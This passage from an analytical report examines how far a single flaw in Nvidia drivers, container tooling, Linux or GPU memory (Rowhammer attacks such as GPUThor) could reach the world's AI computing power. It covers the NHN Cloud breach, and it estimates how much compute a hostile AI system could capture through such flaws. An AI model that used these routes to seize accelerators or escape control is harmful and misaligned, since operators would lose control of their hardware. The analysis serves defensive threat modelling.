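These numbers are rough. The uncertainty for a single chip model usually extends about 1.5-fold in either direction, and Epoch AI is least confident in its Amazon figures. H100-equivalents compare only the peak speed that manufacturers list for 8-bit arithmetic, so they ignore differences in memory and software. The count also leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, but Epoch AI notes that those two companies make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do.

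The estimates are also a year old, and the computing power added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's position looked stable at the end of 2025. It supplied 65.5% of the computing power sold in the fourth quarter, according to *Ranked*, Voronoi's chart of chip sales.

### Why other figures are higher

The press often reports that Nvidia has about 90% of the market. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, repeats the figure without saying what it measures. Epoch's sales data for the third quarter of 2025 show how much Nvidia's share depends on the measure used.

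| What is counted | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Number of accelerators sold | 38% |
| Computing power sold | 61% |
| Money spent on accelerators | 77% |
| Money spent, leaving out Google's and Amazon's own chips | 87% |
| Computing power of Nvidia and AMD GPUs only | 92% |

Nvidia's share of chips is low because a typical Nvidia GPU does the work of several TPUs or Trainium chips. Its share of spending is high because it charges much more for the same computing power. One H100-equivalent cost about $17,000 when bought as Nvidia B300s and about $4,400 as Google's TPU v6e. Part of that gap comes from Epoch's method, which values a TPU at what Google pays its supply partners, while Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's profit. The familiar 90% is close to the figures in the last two rows, so it probably leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon build for their own data centres. It is useful to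 an investor comparing Nvidia with AMD, but it is the wrong figure for estimating how many of the world's accelerators share a flaw.

Counting chips in research papers produces a similar number for a different reason. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often papers name each kind of chip and projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of mentions in 2026. Academics write most open papers, and they use what they can afford. The most cited chip, the A100 from 2020, has almost a third of all mentions, although its generation supplied only about 2% of the computing power sold by September 2025. The leading AI companies publish little of their best work, and papers that used a model over the internet seldom name the chip it ran on. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7% even as Google was installing them in huge numbers.

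*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined about 3,900 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of them and no sign of any training chip for at least 40%. Nvidia therefore appears in at least two thirds of the models that left some trace. The method relies on clues such as references to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and it counts each model once, regardless of how many GPUs were used to train it.

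Measured by computing power, AI chips are more varied than the Windows comparison suggests. The effective number of types is about 3.0 for the five makers that Epoch tracks, compared with the 1.39 that Hernandez-Castro and Rossman found for desktop operating systems.

### How much of Nvidia's computing power a flaw would have to hit

A flaw confined to Nvidia products can reach half of the world's AI computing power only if it affects most of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's share is 60%, the flaw must affect 83% of Nvidia computing power (0.5 ÷ 0.6). If the share is 65%, it must affect 77%. Windows had 94% of its market in 2002, so an attacker could have compromised half of all PCs by hitting only 53% of Windows machines.

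If Nvidia makes 60% of AI chips, an attacker has to hit five sixths of Nvidia's chips to affect half of the total, which leaves little room for error. Even if every Nvidia chip has the flaw and the attacker can reach 90% of them, the attack falls short if operators protect just 8% of the reachable chips in time. It would then hit 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.92 of the total, or slightly less than half.

The attacker would also have to go beyond the largest companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers", together own 71% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's count, but much of that comes from TPUs and Trainium chips rather than Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that the same five accounted for 55% to 60% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, with Microsoft at 21%, Meta at about 13%, and Amazon and Google at about 9% each. If their share of Nvidia's computing power is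 similar, an attack that hit every Nvidia chip at all five would reach only 36% to 39% of the world's total. To reach half, it would also have to hit many machines belonging to smaller owners, such as specialist GPU clouds, national computing projects and companies in China. Some of these owners may be easier targets, but the attacker would have to break into more organisations.

A defect in the silicon may affect only one generation of chips. Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation, made up about 35% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of September 2025, and the previous generation, Hopper, made up 28%, so a defect in either one alone could not have affected half. This protection was temporary. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Blackwell's successor, Rubin, by July 2026, so nearly everything it sold in the first half of that year was presumably Blackwell. If Nvidia kept a 65%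 share of sales and the market kept growing at the same rate, Blackwell alone passed half of the world's AI computing power around the middle of 2026, or later if Nvidia's share was lower.

Counting each chip generation as a separate type raises the effective number of types from 3.0 to about 5, but this is justified only for flaws in the silicon. One Nvidia driver serves several generations, so they count as one type for a flaw in the driver code they share.

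### Which chips the leading AI developers use

The companies that build the most capable models differ more in which chips they use than the overall market suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, owned or rented, each of five developers was using at the end of 2025. The explorer's documentation provides most of the evidence on their chips.

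| Developer | Computing power used (H100-equivalents) | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly Nvidia, rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google as a whole owns about 75% TPU and 25% Nvidia |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | About half Amazon Trainium2 by electrical power, the rest TPU and Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta as a whole owns about 80% Nvidia and 20% AMD |
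| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Nvidia |

The entry for SpaceXAI is based on its largest sites. Air Street Press lists 200,000 Hopper GPUs at the Colossus 1 data centre and about 110,000 newer Nvidia GPUs being installed at Colossus 2.

If DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have the same mix of chips as their parent companies, Nvidia supplied about 58% of the five developers' combined computing power if all of Anthropic's non-Amazon chips were TPUs, and about 68% if they were all Nvidia's. Frontier developers therefore depend on Nvidia about as much as the rest of the world does.

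Dependence on Nvidia varies widely between companies. A flaw that stopped every Nvidia GPU at the end of 2025 would have left OpenAI and SpaceXAI with almost no computing power, while Google would have kept about three quarters of its computing power and Anthropic at least 45%. Even if such a flaw had stopped most of the world's accelerators, at least two leading developers could have kept running large AI systems. That is a considerable reserve for anyone who counts legitimate companies' compute as a defence against a hostile AI system.

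The mix of chips is changing, though not in one direction. OpenAI has publicly contracted for 26 gigawatts of future capacity. Air Street Press counts 10 gigawatts of this as Nvidia systems, 6 as AMD chips and 10 as custom chips developed with Broadcom. Most of this capacity has not been built yet. OpenAI also serves some users from Cerebras chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Anthropic has large commitments for TPUs and Trainium, but according to Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres, in 2026 it also began to rent capacity at Colossus 1, which adds Nvidia chips to its fleet.

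### The software above the chips

Sharing increases higher up the stack. Software that began on Nvidia machines, or on ordinary servers, often runs on TPUs and Trainium chips too.

| Layer | Commonest choice | Who departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Nvidia GPU | Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium), Meta in part (AMD), Chinese companies in part (Huawei) |
| Driver and chip firmware | Nvidia's, in several branches | Makers of other chips, who each write their own |
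| Kernel | Linux | Microsoft, whose host servers run a system based on Windows |
| Hypervisor | KVM, a part of Linux | Microsoft (Hyper-V), and clouds that rent out whole servers with no hypervisor |
| Orchestration | Kubernetes and Slurm | Google and Meta, for much of their own work |
| Communication library | Nvidia's NCCL | Makers of other chips |
| Training framework | PyTorch | Google (JAX) |

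Nvidia maintains several numbered branches of its data-centre driver. An ordinary branch gets fixes for about a year and a long-term one for three years, so a cautious operator can stay on an old branch while others move to a new one. This protects the operator from a mistake that Nvidia has just introduced, because only the newest branch contains it. There is little protection against older mistakes, because branches share most of their code and a flaw that has gone unnoticed for years is likely to be in all of them.

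The large clouds differ most in the hosts they build around the GPUs. Amazon's Nitro design moves networking, storage and management from the main processor to separate cards, leaving only a thin hypervisor on the host. Amazon designed it so that its staff cannot log in to the host. Google uses its own security chip, Titan, to check a server's firmware at start-up. It also wrote its own replacement for QEMU, the program that usually works alongside KVM to imitate disks, network cards and other devices for a virtual machine. Microsoft builds on Hyper-V, which has no common origin with KVM.

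These differences can keep a flaw from affecting every cloud. In 2015 researchers disclosed VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy disk drive that could let an attacker break out of a virtual machine. Many providers had to patch it, but Google's cloud was unaffected because it did not use QEMU. Likewise, an attacker who used one Nvidia driver flaw to take over virtual machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft would need a different way out at each. However, Amazon's and Google's hypervisors both use KVM, so a flaw in its core could be present in both. Smaller GPU clouds more often buy finished servers close to Nvidia's own designs, so their hosts are more alike. Even custom hosts may contain management controllers from the same few suppliers that other clouds use.

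Linux is the most widely shared part. The drivers for Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs, TPUs, Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips all run on it. Even on Microsoft's Windows-based hosts, customers who rent GPUs mostly run Linux inside their virtual machines. If 95% of the world's AI computing power depends on Linux (an illustrative figure, though probably not far off), an attacker exploiting a flaw in every copy would have to hit only 53% of that computing power to reach half of the world's total, the same share as for Windows in 2002.

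But the copies of Linux are far from identical. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each maintain their own versions, and many customers choose another, such as Ubuntu. Dirty Pipe, a serious flaw disclosed in 2022, let any user overwrite files they should only have been able to read. It affected kernels from version 5.8 onward, so machines running older kernels were not affected. The location of a vulnerable kernel also matters, because one inside a virtual machine does not control the host. Linux therefore meets the first condition, presence, more easily than any Nvidia product does, but reaching the flaw everywhere is just as hard.

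Orchestration software is also shared across different kinds of chip. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service runs both Nvidia and Trainium servers, and Google's runs both Nvidia and TPU servers. Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, can assign jobs to almost any hardware. At the end of 2024, Nvidia completed its purchase of Run:ai, which makes a program for dividing GPUs among jobs on Kubernetes, and in December 2025 it bought SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm. A mistake at Nvidia could therefore affect some clusters that contain no Nvidia chips. However, Slurm is open source and operators decide when to install a new version, which makes it less dangerous than software that updates itself.

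PyTorch, the usual framework for writing and training AI models, runs on all the main kinds of accelerator. Google mostly uses its own framework, JAX, which also runs on Nvidia GPUs. A flaw in a framework normally gives an attacker only the permissions of the job that uses it, so it threatens the models and data in that job more than the server. A release containing malicious code could still reach many companies at once. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package under the name of one that PyTorch depends on. The package stole files from Linux machines whose owners installed PyTorch's daily test builds during a few days that month, but it didn't affect people who used the stable version.

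Communication libraries pass data between accelerators working on the same job. Nvidia's is NCCL, and AMD, Amazon, Google and Huawei each supply their own software for this. AMD based its library, RCCL, on Nvidia's code, so a flaw in the inherited code could be in both libraries.

Rival accelerators also share physical parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and nearly all the fast memory attached to them comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A manufacturing defect could in principle appear in chips that share no software, although each company's tests might catch it first.

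### What is not public

No cloud company publishes a full list of the driver, firmware and kernel versions its machines run, or how many machines run each one. Epoch's sales figures imply that Nvidia had sold more than 4 million of the main Hopper models by late 2025, but Air Street Press could trace only about 461,000 installed Hopper GPUs, roughly one in nine, to named clusters by July 2026. Ríos and colleagues found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which chips trained which model, or how much of its computing power comes from each supplier. Google does not say how much of DeepMind's work runs on Nvidia GPUs, so the estimate above had to assume that DeepMind resembles the rest of the company.

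The public evidence can therefore put an upper limit on how many accelerators a flaw in a given product might affect, but it cannot show how many run the vulnerable version. Even the cloud company may not know which driver versions are in use, because a customer who rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU attached usually runs the driver inside that machine and decides when to update it. Customers in the same data centre can have different versions, and they don't have to tell the provider which one they use.

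## Flaws in Nvidia's drivers and container software

Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in Nvidia's driver and container software since 2024. In December 2026 NHN Cloud, a South Korean provider, announced that an attacker had used a driver flaw to break into its AI data centre. Almost every Nvidia GPU in a data centre depends on this driver. A flaw in it could therefore be present in more than half of the world's AI computing power, but it is far less certain how much of that an attacker could reach.

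### Why the driver is a sensitive place

Programs send the driver requests to reserve GPU memory, share some of it with the main processor, and start calculations. The part of the driver that runs in the kernel carries out these requests with full privileges on the machine, even when the program that sent them has almost none.

The driver therefore has to check every request. A program might name memory that belongs to someone else, give a size too large for the space available, or send two requests at once that must be handled one after the other. If the driver misses such a case, the program may be able to overwrite the kernel's memory, which holds the record of each program's rights. A program that can alter that record can give itself administrator rights. Many of these mistakes only crash the host, but that still causes an outage for everyone using it.

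Containers offer little protection against flaws in the GPU driver. A container that does AI work needs the GPU, so the operator can't block its access to the driver, which all the containers on the host share. A virtual machine with a whole GPU runs its own copy of the driver, so a tenant who exploits a flaw in that copy gains control only of the virtual machine they already rent.

An attacker must normally be able to run a program on the machine, through an account, a container or a stolen password, before attacking the Nvidia driver, whereas the Slammer worm needed only a network connection to its victims.

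### Two escapes through the container toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which is separate from the driver, connects containers to the GPU. It runs on the host with administrator rights and handles container images (the files a container starts from) that customers may have written. Both flaws that Wiz found in the toolkit arose when it handled these images with administrator rights.

Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132 to Nvidia in September 2024. It was a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw, in which an attacker can change something after a program checks that it is safe but before the program uses it. A specially made container image could exploit this gap to access the host's files and then take over the host. Nvidia rated the flaw 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover*. The toolkit was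 vulnerable in its default configuration.

An attacker needed only to get a malicious image to run. That is easy on services that run customers' containers on shared machines, and SecurityWeek named Hugging Face and SAP AI Core as examples. An attacker who escaped a container there could also take passwords and keys from the host and use them to enter other parts of the service. Single-user machines were also at risk if the user downloaded an image from an untrustworthy source.

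Wiz estimated that the flaw threatened more than 35% of cloud environments that use Nvidia GPUs. An environment is roughly one organisation's accounts with its cloud providers, so a company with one GPU counts as much as a company with thousands. Suppose 99 environments have ten GPUs each, one has 10,000, and 35 of the 100 have the flaw. About 3% of the GPUs are then in environments with the flaw if the large environment is not among the 35, and 94% if it is. The estimate also covers only whether the flaw is present, not how many of those organisations would ever run an attacker's image.

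The 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-23266, scored 9.0 and was simpler to exploit. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a small helper program on the host with administrator rights. The helper accepted settings from the container image, and one of those settings could make it load code from the same image. A customer could therefore run their own code with the helper's rights, and Wiz did this with a three-line image recipe. Wiz's researchers had submitted the flaw to the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in May, two months before Nvidia published its bulletin.

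Every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7 contained the mistake, but versions older than 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode of operation, so two operators running the same old version might not both be at risk. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could switch off the helper.

Wiz advised operators not to consider internet exposure when deciding which hosts to patch first, because the attack arrives inside a container image. An attacker could trick a developer into running a malicious image, upload one to a service that accepts images, or tamper with a store of images that a company already uses. Firewalls, which helped limit the Storm worm, would do little against any of these attacks.

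Wiz had earlier used similar escapes to reach customers' data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that run AI models for others. It recommended that companies not rely on containers alone to separate customers, but add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

### Flaws in the driver itself

Attackers can also escape a container through Nvidia's driver. In *CUDA de Grâce*, a talk at the security conference Hexacon, Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025) of IBM's X-Force Offensive Research team showed how an attack on the kernel part of the driver could do this and reach other tenants. They targeted a serverless computing service, where customers submit jobs without choosing a server and the provider runs many customers' jobs on the same machines.

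According to an AI-written review published alongside the talk's description, the flaw was a race condition that led to a double free, in which badly timed requests made the driver release the same piece of memory twice. The kernel may then give that memory to two users at once, and one of them can change data that the other relies on. The review also says that Palmiotti and Lovejoy ran the attack against a live AI service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If that is right, the danger extends to the largest providers, but an AI-written review is weak evidence. Either way, they built a working attack, which is stronger evidence than a CVE entry listing what an attacker might achieve.

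Later driver flaws support the suspicion that Nvidia's numbered driver branches share many old mistakes. In May 2026, OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computing for research, warned its members about flaws in the R535, R580 and R595 Linux driver branches. R535 dates from 2023, so an operator who had stayed on it to avoid new mistakes still had to patch.

Nvidia's bulletin of 30 September 2026 was much longer, covering 114 CVEs, 98 of them in the driver, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Nvidia rated 63 of the driver flaws high and 35 medium. They included writing outside the permitted memory, using memory after releasing it, and faulty permission checks. Some were in the kernel part of the driver or in firmware. The consequences ranged from a crash to running an attacker's code.

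Some of the 98 flaws can only crash a machine or leak a little data, and the high count may mean that people searched harder than before. But an attacker with access to many machines can attack more of them with several flaws than with any single one, because a driver version that lacks one flaw may have another.

The bulletin also included a critical flaw (one scoring 9.0 or more) in Nvidia's vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines. The software needs a manager program on the host that takes requests from all of them, so a mistake in the manager may let a tenant escape its virtual machine, the barrier that Wiz recommends.

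The vGPU software had a record of such problems. GCVE (2025), a public database of flaws, describes CVE-2025-23284 as a mistake in the manager that could let a malicious virtual machine overflow the manager's memory and perhaps run code. An older flaw, CVE-2024-0085, let users without special rights carry out privileged operations on the host, and GCVE lists it in three release series.

CISA assessed both flaws soon after they became public. It recorded no known attacks and judged that an attacker could not reliably automate the exploitation of either flaw. Without reliable automation, someone would have to work on each target individually, which makes a simultaneous attack on thousands of hosts much harder. A capable AI system might make such an attack easier by doing the work of many skilled people at once.

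### The NHN Cloud breach

NHN Cloud runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The centre opened in October 2023 and runs AI work for about 200 institutions and companies, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). It has Nvidia H100 GPUs and Korean-made AI chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Securing GPUs to Operations... A Platform for Enhanced Efficiency*. NHN Cloud added Nvidia B300s in August 2026.

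On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud confirmed in a notice that an outsider had gained access to its cloud and installed malware. 이 (2026) quoted the notice in the newspaper Herald Business, in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중*. The first known attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker used a flaw in Nvidia's GPU driver to get into a container in Gwangju. NHN Cloud later found malicious code on hypervisors and signs that some customers' virtual servers running on them had communicated with outside machines.

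Accounts differ on how many hypervisors the malware reached. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), which summarises a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, mentions one, while Faisal mentions several. Faisal also reports that the intrusion exposed the content of services on the affected customers' servers.

NHN Cloud blocked two outside addresses that the attacker had used and isolated the machines involved. It also revoked access rights that might have leaked and shut off the programming interface (API) of a management tool that the attacker had compromised. Antipov (2026) reported in *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* that the company restored API access in all its cloud regions on the morning of 7 December. A flood of hostile traffic had disrupted another region on 4 December,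 but NHN Cloud has not connected it to the breach.

The company initially said it had found no leak of personal data. On 8 December NHN Payco, a payment service in the same group that uses NHN Cloud, announced that attackers had obtained data on about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants. The data included some resident registration numbers and identity photos, though Payco said it had encrypted the most important information and the keys were safe, according to The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026).

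이데일리's *NHN페이코, 606만 회원정보 유출…클라우드 사고 여파* (2026) described the leak as a confirmed effect of the cloud breach. *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출* (김, 2026) was more cautious, saying that the breach appeared to have spread to Payco. *NHN페이코 해킹에 개인정보 570만건 유출…"결제정보는 미포함"(종합)* (이, 2026) reported that the Payco attacker had seized administrator rights over computing infrastructure. The attacker may have gained those rights through stolen passwords or the management tool, so a link between the two incidents does not prove that the driver flaw led to the leak.

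NHN Cloud has not disclosed much of what other GPU operators would need to know. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) notes that the company has not given the CVE, the driver version, the privileges the attacker needed, or the route from the container to the hypervisors. NHN Cloud has also not identified the attacker or said how many customers' systems were affected. ThreatRoundup and Antipov mention five serious driver flaws from Nvidia's September bulletin as candidates, but nobody has established a connection, and the bulletin contained 63 driver flaws with the same rating. It is therefore unclear whether NHN Cloud had failed to install an available patch or had no patch to install.

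NHN Cloud's description is also odd because it presents the driver flaw as the attacker's way in. Only a program already on the machine can send requests to the driver, so a driver flaw normally helps an attacker get out of a container. The attacker may have started with a container of their own, as a paying customer or with a stolen account, and used the driver to reach someone else's. The notice may also have described several steps as one.

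The attacker could have reached the hypervisors from the container in more than one way, too. If the containers ran directly on hosts that also ran virtual machines, the driver flaw alone might have been enough. If they ran inside virtual machines, the attacker would have needed another flaw or a stolen password. The compromised management tool and leaked access rights suggest that the attacker used credentials at some stage, but the attacker may have gained both after taking over the hypervisors.

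If NHN Cloud has identified the cause correctly, the breach is good evidence that attackers use GPU driver flaws against real AI clouds. The published accounts describe malware and stolen data, not hijacked or stopped GPUs, and NHN Cloud is the only provider they name as a victim. The breach is therefore not an example of a flaw disabling or capturing accelerators on a large scale.

NHN Cloud is also small by world standards. It had more than 1,000 H100s across its own data centres before the latest additions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud Recruits Users for National AI Data Center High-Performance Computing*. Digital Today reported that a separate site in Seoul has 7,656 B200s. Capturing that whole site too would have given the attacker about 17,000 more H100-equivalents, less than 0.1% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

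About six days passed between the first known attempt and the company's confirmation of the breach. Hong Jun-ho, a professor of security engineering at Sungshin Women's University in Seoul, said in 한 (2026), *GPU 뚫리면 고객사 서버까지…AI데이터센터 해킹 통로 곳곳에*, that AI data centres should monitor not only networks and servers but also abnormal GPU use, unauthorised computing jobs and changes to administrators' rights. This would help most against an attacker who wanted to run programs on captured GPUs, because that attacker cannot avoid using them.

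### How many GPUs a driver flaw could reach

The danger from a malicious customer depends mainly on how a provider separates its customers.

| How the GPUs are used | Whose programs use the host's driver | What a driver flaw gives a malicious customer |
|---|---|---|
| Several customers' containers on one host | All of those customers | The host and the other customers' work |
| Virtual machines that each have whole GPUs | Nobody's, because each virtual machine has its own driver | Control of their own virtual machine |
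| Virtual machines that share a GPU | All of those customers, through the vGPU manager | Their own virtual machine, or the host if the flaw is in the manager |
| Whole servers rented to one customer | That customer | Full control of servers they already rent |
| Machines that only the owner uses | The owner's staff | Nothing, unless the attacker finds another way in |

One company may use several of these arrangements. NHN Cloud runs the shared centre in Gwangju and also won a contract to operate a cluster costing about 100 billion won for a single customer, the games company Krafton, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud Selected for Krafton's 100 Billion Won GPU Cluster Project*. Customers' exposure can also differ between data centres described as "multi-tenant". NVIDIA (2026) announced plans to expand a multi-tenant data centre of the Korean company NAVER from 55 to 200 megawatts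 by 2028. A driver flaw there will threaten neighbouring customers far less if each gets whole servers than if they share hosts.

As a rough upper limit, malicious customers could reach 9.4 million of the 13 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold, or 47% of the world's total. This estimate leaves out the 3.6 million used by the five leading AI developers, which have little reason to let strangers run containers on the same hosts, even when they rent the hosts from a cloud. Those developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Nvidia supplied at least 3.6 million. The real figure for what malicious customers could reach is probably much lower, because other companies also keep GPUs for their own work and many cloud customers have virtual machines with whole GPUs.

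Hostile code can still get into a closed fleet. Engineers at AI companies download container images and software packages that outsiders publish, so an attacker who corrupted a popular one could get into many fleets and then use a driver flaw to take over each host. If a company lets an AI system write and run training code on its GPUs, that system already has access and, if hostile, could use the same flaw. In both cases the flaw helps only with taking over the host, so the number of accelerators at risk depends mostly on how many fleets run the corrupted software or the hostile AI system.

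The following calculation illustrates an attack through one driver flaw. Each percentage applies to what remains after the row above it, and only Nvidia's share is based on sales estimates.

| Step | Assumed share | Share of the world's AI computing power left |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on Nvidia chips | 60% | 60% |
| Runs an affected driver version | 80% | 48% |
| An attacker can reach it | 30% | 14.4% |
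| Operators have not patched it in time | 50% | 7.2% |

The result is about 7%. Given these figures for Nvidia's share and the affected versions, the flaw could not hit half of the world's total even if the attacker could reach every machine and nobody had installed a patch. The last three percentages would each have to be about 94% for the result to exceed half.

The share that an attacker can reach is the least certain of the four. Each operator can check its own machines for unpatched software, because Nvidia's bulletins list the affected versions. If an attack began before Nvidia had a patch, the unpatched share would be close to 100%. Cloud companies do not publish how many of their GPUs serve several customers on one host, so there is no comparable record for the reachable share. That share also depends on the attacker, since a paying customer, a spy inside a cloud company and someone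 who has corrupted a popular container image can each reach different machines. The flaw would hit 1.2% of the world's AI computing power if the reachable share were 5%, and 17% if it were 70%.

Even 7% was about 1.4 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, more than Anthropic was using at the time. A hostile AI system that captured this much would hold it in pieces scattered across many providers, so it would struggle to train one large model, but it could still run many copies of existing models. The legitimate owners would keep about 13 times as much.

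## Flaws in the chips and their memory

A physical flaw could be present in every accelerator of one design and, unlike a driver flaw, would remain for as long as the chips run. Since 2025 researchers have published five attacks that exploit such a flaw in the memory of Nvidia GPUs. They have made the attacks work only on workstation and gaming cards, which supply little of the world's AI computing power. The closest precedent for a nearly universal hardware flaw is Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws present in every major cloud in January 2018.

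### How reading memory can change it

Memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and their charge leaks away, so the hardware has to refresh every row at least about 30 times a second. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. A program that opens one row many thousands of times between two refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row. Researchers first described this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory in 2014.

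The program changes data without accessing it, so the usual limits on which memory it may use do not stop it. The most valuable target is a page table, the record of which parts of memory each program can reach. An attacker who flips the right bit in a page table may be able to rewrite the rest of it and then read or change all of the GPU's memory.

Memory makers have added a defence that looks for rows opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get around it by also opening many decoy rows, so that the defence loses track of the rows whose neighbours need refreshing.

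Error-correcting code (ECC) memory is a second defence. It stores check bits alongside the data, probably one byte for every 16 bytes on Nvidia's workstation cards. The code can correct one wrong bit in each group of 16 bytes, and can detect two but not correct them. If three bits are wrong, it may change the data to another wrong value without warning. ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and can slow AI work by up to 10%, so some owners leave it off.

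### Two kinds of GPU memory

Workstation cards, gaming cards and some server GPUs use GDDR memory, whose chips lie flat on the circuit board around the GPU. The largest AI accelerators, including Nvidia's A100, H100 and B300, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked right beside the processor.

Individual HBM cells work in much the same way as those in other DRAM, so HBM is not immune to Rowhammer in principle. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory tests in which opening a row about 20,000 times flipped bits in HBM2, an older version. Those tests used special equipment to control the memory directly, whereas an attacker would have to flip bits from an ordinary program on a GPU, with the built-in defences working.

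### From eight flips to control of the host

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. A University of Toronto team used it on four sections of the memory of an Nvidia A6000, from the 2020 Ampere generation, and flipped eight bits. The attack flipped none on an A100 or an RTX 3080 gaming card. A single flip in the right place cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, Lin and colleagues reported. Error-correcting code (ECC) corrected all the flips. Nvidia cited that result in a July 2025 security notice, which The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes.

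Three more attacks became public in April 2026. Each went beyond damaging data and took over the host computer by corrupting the GPU's page tables.

*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, also measured how common the flaw is by testing 25 cards, all with Samsung memory. Bits flipped on 16 of the 17 A6000s but on none of the eight cards from the later Ada generation. Among the 16 vulnerable A6000s, the rate ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. On the card the team used to demonstrate the full attack, an ordinary program took about a minute on average to gain access to all of the host's memory.

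Wan's *GeForge* added the RTX 3060 gaming card to the affected models and reports that a single flipped bit was enough to let an attacker read and write memory at will. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes a press report of 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on the A6000.

GDDRHammer and GeForge both needed the host's IOMMU to be off. This hardware feature limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and many computers ship with it disabled. GPUBreach, the third attack, worked with the IOMMU on, because it corrupted data that the Nvidia driver trusts. ECC still had to be off, but *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

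Earlier attacks opened decoy memory rows about as often as the rows that did the damage. The attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) opened the damaging rows much more often and still escaped the built-in defence. With error correction (ECC) off, it caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Ampere workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The A5000 had the highest rate.

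| Attack | Public since | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | No |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Yes, with ECC and the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Yes, with ECC off |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Yes, with ECC and the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Yes, even with both on |

ECC would still have corrected nearly all of GPUThor's flips. The four cards produced about 189,000 flipped bits in the sections tested, and more than 99% were the only flip in their 16-byte group. But 387 groups had two flips, and two groups had three. At such high rates, an attacker can wait for the rare cases that ECC cannot handle.

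The team tested this with ECC enabled only on its own A6000, because the provider of its other cards did not let customers enable it. About once an hour, the attack caused an error that ECC detected but could not correct, which stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. Nine such errors in one section of memory, or 512 on the whole card, make the GPU signal that it qualifies for replacement. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says an attacker could reach that point in less than a day. An attacker who wanted only an outage could therefore also leave the owner with a hardware bill.

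The A6000 also produced one triple flip that ECC turned into a wrong value without warning. The researchers used it to take control of the host while the IOMMU was on. After a detected error, the GPU kept running for about a hundredth of a second before it stopped. This let the researchers exploit some of the detected errors too, but only with the IOMMU off. The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

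### Whether data-centre chips are affected

Press accounts differ on which GPUs GPUThor works on. The Next Web reports that it takes over the host on all four workstation cards with ECC on, but Lin and colleagues demonstrated this only on the A6000. The Next Web also repeats BleepingComputer's report that the attack could still work on the A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM.

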